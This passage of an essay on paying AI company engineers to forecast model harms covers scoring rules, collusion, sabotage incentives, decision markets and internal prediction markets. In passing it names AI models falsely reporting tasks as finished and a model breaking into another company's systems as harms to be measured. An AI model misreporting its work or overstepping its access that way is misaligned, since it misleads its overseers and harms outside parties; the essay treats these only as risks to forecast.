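In the example, the three engineers together receive 1.44 if the harm happens and 3.24 if it does not, whether they report honestly or all write 60%. They can still make deals that each expects to profit from on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) describes rules that also prevent such deals.

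The simple rule would be a poor choice for an office. In a team of ten, it multiplies the error of the other nine by 81, so an engineer would gain far more by misleading colleagues than by forecasting well. The company can discourage collusion more easily by paying the team openly for a joint forecast and also asking each member for a private estimate that doesn't affect anyone's pay, so that nobody gains by hiding a disagreement. If the company pays individuals instead, it should look for identical forecasts at unusual numbers, such as 23% from three engineers.

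### Influencing the judge and not looking for harm

Chan noted that a developer who runs the tests could change the results to fit its predictions. Within a company, an employee could do this just by disputing some of the results. An engineer who forecast 12 cases and learns that the classifier found 20 has a reason to dispute eight of them, but no reason to mention cases the classifier missed. If nearly all objections move the result towards the objector's forecast, they are probably biasing it. A judge who hasn't seen the forecasts should review each disputed case, along with one that the classifier nearly flagged.

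Someone who doesn't look for harm is harder to catch. An engineer who forecast 2 cases per 100,000 gains if nobody investigates a vague complaint, or if a planned improvement to the monitoring is delayed by a month. Warning signs include fewer investigations after low forecasts, and harms that customers or journalists find before the company does.

A company can estimate how many cases it is missing by having two teams search the same conversations separately. Suppose one team finds 60 false reports of finished tasks, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so its 50 are probably about half of all the cases, for a total of about 100. Together the teams found 80, so they missed about 20. If both teams overlook the same difficult cases, the true total is higher.

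Engineers might also change the harm itself, by causing it or by leaving a fault unrepaired, which calls for different safeguards.

### Checking one team's record

Suppose a company suspects a team of exaggerating risks. For each question, it asks for a named forecast, which goes to executives, and an anonymous one, which goes to an outside firm. The firm pays for the accuracy of the anonymous forecasts without telling managers who wrote them, and releases only the averages, after the launch. An engineer therefore can't use the anonymous forecast to avoid blame or influence the launch. Suppose also that every named forecast was 20%, and that harm happened 8% of the time for each kind of question.

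| Kind of harm | Questions | Named forecast | Average anonymous forecast | Harms | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 100 | 20% | 9% | 8 | Strategic pessimism |
| Unsafe medical advice | 100 | 20% | 19% | 8 | Honest caution |
| Leaks of private data | 25 | 20% | 20% | 2 | Possibly bad luck |

Bickel and Kim's test gives a range within which the actual frequency should fall 99% of the time if forecasts of *f* are calibrated and there are *N* of them:

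**f ± 2.576 × √(f × (1 − f) / N)**

For 25 forecasts of 20%, the range is from zero to 41%, so the data leak forecasts could have been accurate and the period unusually quiet. For 100 forecasts, the range is 10% to 30%, which excludes 8%. The company needs at least 74 questions before a gap between 20% and 8% falls outside the range. Rare harms again take hundreds of questions. If the team forecasts 4% and the true risk is 2%, it takes about 640.

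The medical forecasts were too high, but the engineers believed them. Punishing them for dishonesty would be unfair, and showing them their record might be enough to correct the error. For break-ins, however, they told executives 20% and anonymously told the outside firm 9%. The company could detect a gap like this before any question has settled. If the gap between named and anonymous forecasts varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average gap of 11 points reaches two standard errors after eight questions, or two releases' worth. The comparison works only if the engineers trust the firm to keep their names secret.

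These question counts are correct only if the outcomes are independent. If the 100 medical questions came in groups of five that always settled the same way, they would carry only as much information as 20 independent questions, and the company couldn't rule out luck. The company should also leave out of the scoring any question where managers changed the product after reading the forecast, because a warning that led to a repair will look exaggerated.

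A company that repeats the test every month will eventually seem to find bias in an honest team, just by chance. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results, and *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) does the same for comparing two forecasters. In a simple test of this kind, an auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against each 20% forecast as if the true risk were 10%. The stake grows by an eighth each time no harm happens and halves each time harm does. If the forecasts are right, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. It ends at almost $200 on the medical questions and at $3.75 on the data leaks.

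## Forecasts that change what happens

Ordinary scoring theory suits weather forecasters because neither they nor their forecasts affect the weather. At an AI company, an engineer who forecasts a harm may be able to cause or prevent it, and managers who read the forecast may repair the model or cancel its release. A proper scoring rule can then reward dishonest forecasts and, in some cases, sabotage.

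### Profiting from a harm one has forecast

Suppose a bonus is a fixed sum minus *B* times the Brier score. An engineer who reported a probability of *r* loses B(1 − r)² if the harm happens and Br² if it does not. The harm therefore changes the engineer's bonus by

**gain from harm = B × (2r − 1)**

If *B* is $50,000, an engineer who reported 10% is $40,000 worse off when the harm happens, and one who reported 90% is $40,000 better off. Anyone who reported more than 50% profits from the harm.

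An engineer who plans ahead can profit from rarer harms too. If the true risk is *p*, an honest forecaster expects to lose B × p × (1 − p). An engineer who forecasts 100% and then causes the harm loses nothing. Compared with forecasting honestly, this saves $980 on average if the true risk is 2%, and $10,500 if it is 30%.

Few people on a $400,000 salary would risk dismissal and prosecution for $980. They are more likely to do nothing to prevent a harm they have forecast. For example, an engineer who has forecast a 90% chance of a data leak and then notices the open port that would cause it could lose $40,000 by closing the port.

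An engineer who forecasts 0% and then prevents the harm earns the same bonus as one who forecasts 100% and causes it. A company would gladly pay for prevention, and it can remove the reward for sabotage by scoring every forecast above 50% as 50%, so that harm never increases anyone's bonus. The company then no longer rewards engineers for distinguishing a 60% risk from a 90% risk, but it would presumably block either release. The same cap works for the logarithmic score.

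Subtracting a baseline's score from the engineer's removes this protection. If the baseline forecast is *b*, the gain from harm becomes 2B(r − b), so anyone who forecasts more than the baseline profits from the harm. With a baseline of 2%, an engineer who reported 12% is $10,000 better off if the harm happens than if it doesn't. The baseline scores very badly when a rare harm occurs, so everyone who gave a higher forecast scores better than the baseline.

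To avoid this, the company can replace the baseline's actual score with its expected score, b(1 − b), which is known in advance. The bonus then depends more on luck. An engineer who copied the 2% baseline would receive $960 if nothing happened and lose $47,040 if the harm occurred, instead of getting nothing either way. The company would need a large fixed sum to cover that loss.

### Rules that never reward harm

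In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied the general form of this problem. One of their examples is a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully, which could give staff a reason to sabotage the product. They worked out which proper scoring rules never reward an act that hurts the organisation paying for the forecasts.

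For a yes-or-no question, a company can build such a rule by deducting a further *B* from the plain Brier bonus whenever the harm happens. The deduction doesn't depend on the report, so the rule stays proper. Harm now costs the engineer 2B(1 − r), which is never negative, so forecasts above 50% need no cap. But the fixed sum that keeps every bonus from falling below zero doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, and the company pays nearly all of it each time a rare harm doesn't happen.

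The cost also grows with the number of forecasters. Shi and colleagues found that with *n* forecasters, a scheme that never rewards harm can cost roughly *n* times as much as one without that safeguard. Thirty engineers could otherwise share one reward, with each paid for improving on the previous person's forecast. But if any of them could cause the harm, each needs a personal stake in avoiding it.

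Forecasts of rates need a slightly different formula. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a software worker who forecasts how long a task will take and also controls how fast it gets done. A worker paid only for accuracy might slow down to match the forecast. The paper shows that a score can reward both honesty and best effort if it is proper for the mean and never improves when the task takes longer.

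The same idea works for a rate of harm. If forecasts and measured rates both run from 0 to 60 cases per 100,000, one suitable formula, in dollars, is

**bonus = 7,200 − r² − 2m × (60 − r)**

where *r* is the forecast and *m* the measured rate.

| What the engineer does | Forecast | Measured rate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts honestly and leaves the fault | 40 | 40 | $4,000 |
| Forecasts honestly, then finds a fix | 40 | 10 | $5,200 |
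| Plans the fix and forecasts its result | 10 | 10 | $6,100 |
| Forecasts a fix and never makes it | 10 | 40 | $3,100 |

Unlike the Soviet formula, this one leads engineers to report the mean. However, Bacon and colleagues assumed that workers don't mind making the effort. The extra $1,200 removes the reason to leave a fault alone, but it may not persuade anyone to give up a weekend to fix it. They also assumed that nobody could report an unfinished task as finished, which here means assuming that engineers can't hide cases.

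The engineer's manager needs a similar contract. If the manager earns a bonus for accuracy and the engineer earns one for beating the manager's forecast, they have a reason to agree on a high forecast and let the rate rise to meet it. Bacon and colleagues avoid this by giving both people scores that reward accuracy and fall as the outcome gets worse.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

Suppose a badly configured service gives a new model a 40% chance of breaking into another company's systems. A repair would cut the risk to 1%, and managers order repairs whenever a forecast exceeds 5%. If an engineer forecasts 40%, managers order the repair and the risk falls to 1%. If the engineer forecasts 1%, they don't order it and the risk stays at 40%. Any other forecast would also be wrong, because the risk always ends up at either 1% or 40%.

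*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which stops the rise. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a forecast of high inflation that leads people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. The paper shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their forecasts alone. If an AI company's forecast that hackers will find a flaw in its product leaked, it could attract hackers and make the discovery more likely.

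The table compares several ways the company can treat a successful warning of the break-in. Unless stated otherwise, the baseline is 2%, the scale is $50,000, and the company pays for improvement on the baseline's actual score. An engineer who wants to avoid a repair does best by reporting exactly 5%.

| Treatment of the question | Average pay for reporting 40%, which leads to a repair | Average pay for reporting 5%, which does not |
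|---|---|---|
| Score it as usual | −$7,600 | $1,095 |
| Cancel it after a repair | $0 | $1,095 |
| Ask for separate forecasts with and without the repair | $5 | $1,095 |
| Freeze the forecast and test the unrepaired version | $7,220 | $1,095 |
| Cancel it, and pay $3,000 for an accepted repair | $3,000 | $1,095 |
| Cancel it, and use the baseline's expected score | $0 | −$17,145 |

A company should cancel the question when it checks a team's record for bias. But if it also cancels the question when it calculates pay, the engineer gains $1,095 by keeping quiet about a 40% risk.

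The third row uses a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if the company takes a given action. The engineer forecasts 40% without the repair and 1% with it, and both numbers can be right. Boeken and colleagues prove that such forecasts are reliably possible only if they affect the outcome through the stated action alone. If a high number also makes the night shift watch the logs more closely, the company has to include the extra monitoring in the action. Conditional forecasts give managers what they need to decide on the repair. But once the company makes the repair, it can score only the 1%, so the engineer could have forecast 90% without the repair and received the same $5.

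Freezing the forecast solves this when somebody can still measure the unrepaired version. For a common misbehaviour, the measurement team can count cases in the first few days, before a repair reaches users. Some Covid forecasters similarly predicted only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. For a break-in, testers could run the unrepaired model in isolation and see whether it attacks a planted target, if the original question named this test. The score then depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

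A payment for accepted repairs suits rare harms that nobody can test well. In this example, the $3,000 payment is more than any engineer could expect to earn by reporting a 5% risk, however high the true risk is. But a reviewer who confirms that a fault exists may not know whether it carried a 10% or a 40% risk, so the payment rewards the warning even if the forecast was inaccurate. It also gives engineers a reason to plant faults and then find them. Someone outside the team should check where each fault came from before the company pays.

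The scheme in the last row makes hiding the risk very expensive, but it encourages mild exaggeration. An engineer who believes the risk is 4% expects to lose $940 by reporting 4% and nothing by reporting 6%, because the company would then make the repair and cancel the question. Some repairs would be unnecessary, but that is usually better than leaving a dangerous fault in place. A company should freeze forecasts for misbehaviours it can measure, but paying for accepted repairs is probably better for rare incidents.

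### Forecasts that block a release

Boutilier would pay forecasters to offset what their shares lose when a launch is delayed. This relies on the company seeing the outcome whatever it decides. In his example, a mayor decides whether to rent a banquet hall and sees whether it rains either way. But if a company blocks a model's launch, the model harms nobody, so there is no outcome against which to score forecasts of its harm.

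Forecasters can therefore influence which of their forecasts are scored. Suppose an engineer believes a release has a 10% risk of serious harm, and executives block any release with a forecast above 5%. If the company pays a fixed sum minus $50,000 times the Brier score, and the whole sum when it blocks a release, the engineer has an incentive to get the release blocked, which saves $4,500 on average. If the company instead pays $50,000 times the improvement in Brier score over a 2% forecast, and nothing for blocked releases, the engineer has an incentive to understate the risk, because reporting 5% earns $195 on average and reporting 10% earns nothing.

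Economists have studied this problem through decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed. A decision market has a separate prediction market for each option. The decision maker reads the prices, chooses an option and cancels the markets for the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the market was already right about B. The expert can expect to earn more by claiming that B is hopeless, because the manager then hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast.

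In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result, showing that honesty can be strictly the best policy in their decision markets if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.

Suppose two engineers agree about everything except the danger of a model the company will certainly not release. Any given report will earn them both the same pay, because the company will never observe the one thing they disagree about. So the same report is best for both, even though their beliefs differ, and at least one of them has no strict reason to be honest.

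If every option has some chance of being chosen, the company can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by dividing each score by the probability with which it chose the option it took. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that every question might be marked, and that questions less likely to be marked carry proportionally more weight, they have no reason to neglect any.

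### Why a company should not release a feared model at random

Under this scheme, a company that wanted honest forecasts about dangerous models would have to release some of them. If its engineers think a model has a 30% chance of contributing to a serious attack on a hospital, and the company releases such models with a probability of 1%, each model adds a 0.3% chance of an attack. The patients have not consented to this risk, and no executive could justify it to them after an attack.

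It would also be expensive. If the probability of release is 1%, the company has to multiply scores by 100, so a scale of $50,000 becomes $5 million for each engineer. Lowering that probability reduces the danger but raises the largest possible payment without limit.

The lottery probably wouldn't work anyway. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every option has a chance of being chosen. Engineers would rightly expect managers to cancel the release if the lottery selected a dangerous model.

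A company can still choose at random between options it considers acceptable. If two sets of safeguards both seem safe enough, it can toss a coin to choose one and double the scores of forecasts about the one it uses. The company learns whether its engineers can tell good safeguards from slightly better ones, but little about how they would judge a dangerous model.

Staged release and small trials provide more data. If a product has 100 million conversations a week, a trial with 1% of them produces at least a million responses. At a rate of 12 per 100,000, about 120 of those would be cases of the harm, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10%. Each version gets some users, so the company can score every forecast without a multiplier. But limiting a trial to 1% of users does not reduce every danger to 1%, because a single determined attacker among them may be enough to cause the harm.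 Small trials therefore suit harms such as false reports and bad spreadsheets better than help with cyberattacks. If a model is too risky even for a trial, deployment simulation can estimate the rate of common misbehaviours.

Another approach is to make forecasters compete in pairs. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) considers payments that always add up to zero, such as each forecaster's own score minus the other's. If both know the same things and report honestly, each expects zero whichever option the company takes, so neither gains by steering it towards a more predictable option. The company can then choose the best option without a lottery. But engineers usually know different things, and one with private knowledge about a release would still want it to go ahead.

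### What the 2025 paper proves

Boeken and colleagues study several of these problems in one framework. They start with the most favourable case, in which forecasters give a separate forecast for each action and influence the outcome only through the action chosen. A correct forecast always exists in this case. But they prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail if the link between forecasts and decisions can take any form. For example, someone who finds traffic on one road hard to predict can forecast a terrible jam there. Drivers then take another road, where the forecaster scores well, and nobody checks the false forecast.

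One solution in the paper is to score the forecast's estimated error and leave out the part of the Brier score that comes from unpredictability. If harm occurs in a fraction *h* of *n* independent trials of the action taken, the penalty is

**(h − r)² − h × (1 − h) / (n − 1)**

For a forecast of 10% and four harms in 20 trials, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.0084, or 0.0016. A correct forecast has an average penalty of zero however unpredictable the harm is, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the company towards predictable options. The formula needs at least two trials of the action, so it works for questions about rates, which have millions of responses, but not for a release that might cause one disaster, which is a single trial. Forecasts for actions the company doesn't take still aren't scored.

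The paper's other solution assumes that the company always takes the action with the best expected result according to the forecast. It pays the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the company, and adds a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the drop in the forecaster's main payment if the company took a worse action. Otherwise the forecaster might recommend a worse action that is easier to predict.

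Suppose a company values a successful launch at $10 million, a launch followed by serious harm at minus $200 million, and a cancelled launch at zero. It pays an engineer between nothing and $50,000, in proportion to the value of the outcome. If the risk of harm is 2%, launching is worth $5.8 million more on average than cancelling, and the accuracy bonus can be at most about $1,380. The limit falls to about $380 at a 4% risk and to zero at about 4.8%, where launching and cancelling are equally good. The bonus must therefore be smallest for the closest decisions, when managers most need an accurate forecast, and the company has to set it before knowing how close the decision will be.

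Most of this payment is based on the outcome. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, found that when an expert recommends an action and forecasts its result, the proper scoring rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Under these rules, the expert reveals only the expected value of the recommended action. AI engineers already own shares in their company, but the share price may not reflect harm to people outside it. A scheme of this kind would have to deduct that harm explicitly, as the $200 million does here.

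Of the six sample questions, the one about staff coding sessions settles before the public release decision. The company can settle the questions about false reports and Portuguese health answers with a small trial or a simulation. The outside panel can estimate the risk of a hospital attack if the model were released, even if it never is. The questions about break-ins and serious-incident reports have no answers if the company blocks the release. In that case, the company could pay engineers what they usually earn on questions that settle. Engineers would then have little to gain by steering the decision, but also little reason to work hard on a forecast they expect to block the release.

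## Using an internal prediction market instead

A company can let its staff trade on the same questions instead of scoring each engineer. In an internal prediction market, staff buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on "a serious incident this quarter" costs 2 cents, anyone who thinks the risk is 5% expects to profit by buying it. Purchases raise the price until nobody expects to profit by buying more, and managers can then read the price as the group's estimate of the probability.

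To forecast a rate, the company similarly offers one contract for each range, such as 0 to 10, 10 to 20, or more than 20 false reports per 100,000 responses. The prices show how likely the traders think each range is.

### How an automated market maker sets prices

An engineer who wants to buy at 3 cents may wait days for a colleague who wants to sell. Many companies therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price after each purchase. The best-known formula for one is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson, the economist behind decision markets, described in 2003. If a trader moves the price from *s* to *t*, then

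**profit if the event happens = b × log(t / s)**

**profit if it does not = b × log((1 − t) / (1 − s))**

The company chooses *b*, which sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is $1,000, an engineer who moves the price of a serious incident from 2% to 5% pays about $31 for 947 contracts. If the incident happens, the contracts pay $947, for a profit of about $916. If it doesn't, the engineer loses the $31.

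These profits equal *b* times the engineer's improvement on the previous price under the logarithmic score. The rule is therefore proper, meaning that someone who believes the risk is 5% expects to earn the most by buying until the price reaches 5%.

The company's total loss depends only on the first and last prices. Suppose one engineer moves the price from 2% to 5%, a second raises it to 12%, and a third lowers it to 8%. If the incident happens, the first two gain $916 and $875 and the third loses $405. The company pays the difference, $1,386, the same amount it would have paid one person for moving the price straight from 2% to 8%. If the incident happens, the most the company can lose is b × log(1 / opening price), or $3,912 here, when traders have pushed the price almost to 100%. If there is no incident, it can lose at most $20. A market that opened at 50% could cost it up to $693 whether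 or not the incident happens.

A market is much cheaper than scoring people individually when many of them have the same information. If thirty engineers all believe the risk is 5% and the company pays each for improving on a 2% baseline, it pays them about $27,500 in total if an incident occurs. In a market, it pays $916 once, to whoever trades first. Copying also earns nothing, because someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. But an engineer who finds a flaw earns the most by trading before telling anyone, and managers can't tell from the higher price what the flaw is.

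The stakes in this example are too small to pay for much work. An engineer who believes the risk is 5% expects to gain only $16 from the trade. To raise that gain to an hour's pay, or about $200, the company would need a *b* of about $12,300 and would risk losing $48,000.

### How accurate company markets have been

More than two dozen large organisations have used prediction markets, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for Upstart, an AI lending company. Most of the useful numbers come from three studies. In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002), Chen and Plott ran markets at Hewlett-Packard. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials that the published version calls "Firm X". In *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for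 Information Aggregation* (2017), Gillen, Plott and Shum tested a related method at Intel. The table's accuracy figure for Intel comes from their earlier working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

| Company | What staff traded on | Traders | Compared with in-house forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, 1996–1999 | Mostly monthly product sales | 7 to 26 per forecast | Closer in 6 of 8 cases |
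| Google, 2005–2007 | Company goals, outside news and fun topics | 1,465 | 27% lower squared error, on demand for products |
| Ford, 2010 | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | 902 | 26% lower squared error, on sales |
| Koch, 2008–2013 | Economic and political events | 57 | 8% to 9% lower squared error, on economic figures |
| Intel | Sales | not stated | More accurate 59% of the time |

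The results favour markets, but the improvements are modest. At Hewlett-Packard, each forecast had eight to ten contracts, one for each range of outcomes. Trading was open for a week, at lunchtime and in the evenings, to avoid distracting people from urgent work. Across the eight forecasts that can be compared, the market's average error was about 20% and the official forecast's was 22%. In the worst case, the official forecast was 1,838 units and the market's was 1,794, but the company sold only 1,152. The traders evidently shared the planners' mistake, and a market can draw only on what its traders know.

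Ford's market faced the strongest competitor, a professional forecaster whose forecasts guided production. But the comparison covered only 13 weeks, and a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the ranges and thresholds that in-house experts chose when setting up the contracts served as the rival forecasts, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that those experts may have made less effort.

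Intel's method resembled betting at a racetrack, where the winners share the pool. It was most accurate for short-term forecasts and for direct sales. Intel had good reason to try it, because the company found, in a 2007 paper whose abstract Midas Oracle reproduces, that information from customers was often biased by the time it had passed up through sales, marketing and planning teams. Warnings about an AI model may pass through as many layers before they reach the executives who approve its launch.

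### Bad news about the traders' own work

None of these markets covered harm from a product. The closest were on whether a project would finish on time, because traders had to bet on whether they or their colleagues would fail.

Siemens ran one such market in the 1990s. Yagudin and colleagues quote two economists who say the market predicted that Siemens would definitely miss the deadline for a software project, even though the company's planning tools suggested it could meet it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single project.

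Google's evidence is better, and less favorable to internal markets. After statistical adjustments, its market overpriced success on questions about project deadlines by about 24 percentage points. Staff showed no clear optimism about product quality or demand, and were slightly pessimistic about outside news. They were therefore most optimistic about the outcomes they had most control over. The published version of the study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls optimism at Google the most notable flaw in any of the three firms' markets.

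Over all the Google questions with a clearly good or bad outcome, the optimistic bias was about 21 points at the start and had disappeared by the end, two and a half years later. Traders with good records tended to bet against optimistic prices, and those with poor records were more likely to stop trading. An AI company that runs a market for one release will get only the early, biased prices.

The correction also depends on people who understand a project but don't work on it. At Google, project members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on good outcomes. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. If the only people at a laboratory who know an unreleased model well are the thirty who helped to build it, there may be nobody to bet against them.

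The opinions of thirty traders may not be independent either. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on Google, found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of one another. Shared moods also affected trading. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, staff briefly priced good outcomes 3 to 4 points higher. AI engineers who own a lot of their employer's stock might similarly underprice the risk of an incident when the stock rises.

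Still, staff at Google were willing to bet against their bosses. For six quarters the company had failed to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders gave the goal poor odds. A senior manager told a company meeting that he was shocked by the "lack of brown-nosing". He then described changes to the plan and to the kind of candidate the company wanted, and the company made the hire that quarter.

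### Why most companies closed their markets

But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a debacle. They could not name it, but they believe most readers would have heard of it.

Most markets ended more quietly. According to Yagudin and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard's seems to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended, and Google's stopped when its main advocates left. Google later started a new one. The three reviewers are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why they do.

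One likely reason is that good questions are hard to write. Staff must know something about the answer, managers must be unsure what to do, and the rules for settling the question must leave little room for dispute. Few topics meet all three conditions. Questions about outside events attract traders but rarely affect a decision, and few people may know enough to trade on questions that would affect one.

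Trading also takes time. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs the company $1,000 to $40,000 in wages. That is usually more than the market maker in the earlier example could lose. Traders also have to watch for news constantly, because whoever reacts first takes the profit. Companies that keep participation low to save time get less accurate prices.

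Hanson's explanation is that managers dislike what the prices reveal. A manager who misses a deadline can usually say that nobody saw the problem coming, but not if for two months the market price had implied a 15% chance of success. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also suggest less cynical motives. Executives may already know about the problem and not want to discourage the people working on the project. A price that predicts the failure of an important project may also be inside information, which would require a listed company to restrict share trading by staff or tell investors early. For that reason, Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. A listed AI company would have the same problem with a market on serious incidents.

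Defenders of prediction markets argue that none of this is evidence against the markets' accuracy. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) points out that prices at Google, Ford and Firm X beat the alternatives even though the markets had few traders, some with interests of their own. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson replied that this depends on what "worked" means, since the companies had discontinued the markets. Defenders answer the worry that staff will manipulate prices by arguing that anyone who pushes a price too low lets a better-informed colleague profit. That is true if such a colleague exists and is allowed to trade.

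The three reviewers disagreed about what the closures imply. Sempere argued that if markets were as good as advertised, companies such as Google and Microsoft would have kept them and others would have copied them. He therefore blamed high costs and limited usefulness more than office politics. Yagudin replied that companies neglect many good management techniques, and Lifland was unsure. All three preferred to start with something smaller, or to limit markets to a few suitable questions.

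An AI company can reduce costs by running three markets instead of thirty. Managers' dislike of bad news is a bigger problem. Scoring forecasters individually doesn't avoid it, because an average forecast of 30% embarrasses a launch team as much as a market price of 30 cents does. With either method, the company should not let the executives responsible for a launch cancel the forecasts about it.

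### Staff who would profit from an incident

Many people will object that employees should never hold a stake in their employer's failure. The engineer with 947 contracts is $947 better off if the serious incident happens. Individual scores can also reward harm, but a trader can keep buying contracts to build a much larger stake.

It would be a mistake to ban anyone who could cause an incident from buying contracts that pay out if one occurs. The engineers who know most about the model could then only push the price of those contracts down, and managers would see a price that was too low.

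A limit on the number of contracts works better, if the company reduces *b* to match. With a *b* of $1,000 and a limit of 100 contracts each, a worried engineer can raise the price only from 2% to 2.2%, and ten engineers would have to buy their full limit to raise it to 5%. With a *b* of $100, a single engineer can raise the price to 5.3% by buying 100 contracts for $3.38, and would gain at most about $97 from an incident.

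The company can remove even this gain by first giving every trader 100 contracts that pay $1 each if *no* incident happens. An engineer who then buys 100 incident contracts receives $100 either way, so nobody profits from harm, but the engineer still expects to gain by correcting a price that is too low. For thirty traders this costs at most $3,000 a question. Engineers must not be able to sell the free contracts, or they could again profit from an incident.

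The other common approach is to use play money. Google gave its traders an artificial currency, which it converted each quarter into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or $25 to $100 for each active trader. Koch paid nothing and only publicised its best traders. Even so, 57 of the 58 people it invited took part, they made an average of 220 trades each, and their prices showed almost no bias. But a manager had chosen those traders for their expertise, and they were forecasting events outside the company, which are easier to forecast dispassionately.

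Play money also avoids some legal trouble, since real-money markets can fall under gambling or securities law. Even with small prizes, Ford could not reward participants outside the United States. A company that uses play money should avoid giving a large prize to the richest trader. Like a promotion contest, such a prize would encourage extreme bets, which would push the prices of bets on rare harms above the probabilities anyone believed. A raffle avoids this, but its stakes are so low that the market would serve mainly to gather information, not to pay developers for accuracy.

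### Why staff can't bet on public markets

Public prediction markets already offer contracts on AI companies. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. An engineer who thinks poorly of an upcoming model could in principle earn far more by betting on these markets than from any bonus, at no cost to the employer. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest such markets, have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

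In 2026 companies and prosecutors moved to stop this. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used its confidential information on outside prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company said its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. By March it had updated its policy to ban these bets explicitly. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses and found few others with explicit rules, according to its article *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Google had no comment.

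Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported allegations that a Google software engineer had made $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential data about the year's most-searched celebrities. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) shows that Apple had adopted formal restrictions by November.

The law also rules out using public prediction markets. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in March the head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator that oversees these contracts, called it a "myth" that insider trading is allowed in prediction markets. *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises employers to train employees and contractors not to trade on what they learn at work or help others to do so. A developer's forecast of harm is valuable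 because it draws on test results that outsiders can't see, so a pay scheme that relied on public markets would require staff to break these rules. The company also couldn't limit how much an engineer stood to gain from a disaster.

An internal market creates a smaller version of the same risk. Any employee who sees an internal price of 30% can bet on the event elsewhere, so the company's policy should treat internal prices as confidential.

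### When a market beats individual scores

A market is the better choice when many people each know a little about an event that none of them controls. A good example is whether outside testers will get a model to write working attack code within 90 days. Staff in security, sales and research may all have relevant information. That information will arrive gradually, and the market price can change every day without anyone organising a new round of forecasts. A market could also work for forecasting the rate of false reports if hundreds of people at the laboratory use the new model before its release.

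Individual forecasts are better than a market when only a few people know the answer. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) combined individual predictions in laboratory experiments, adjusting for each person's attitude to risk, and the result was far more accurate than a thinly traded market. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, but teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, conceded that those markets may have had too little trading.

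Individual forecasts also suit harms that the forecasters could cause, such as a break-in by an agent they configured, because the company can cap each person's reward more easily than in a market. Each forecast includes a written reason, which managers need to repair the fault. A company that wants to base promotions partly on forecasting should not rely on trading profits, because they also reward people for being available to trade when news arrives.

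A market would be a particularly poor way to estimate the risk that a model contributes to an attack on a hospital within five years. Few engineers would wait that long for $1, and settling the contracts earlier at the market's own final price would be worse. Ford used focus groups to settle its first markets on car features, but its later ones paid according to the final market price, so traders profited by guessing what other traders would do, whether or not customers wanted the feature.

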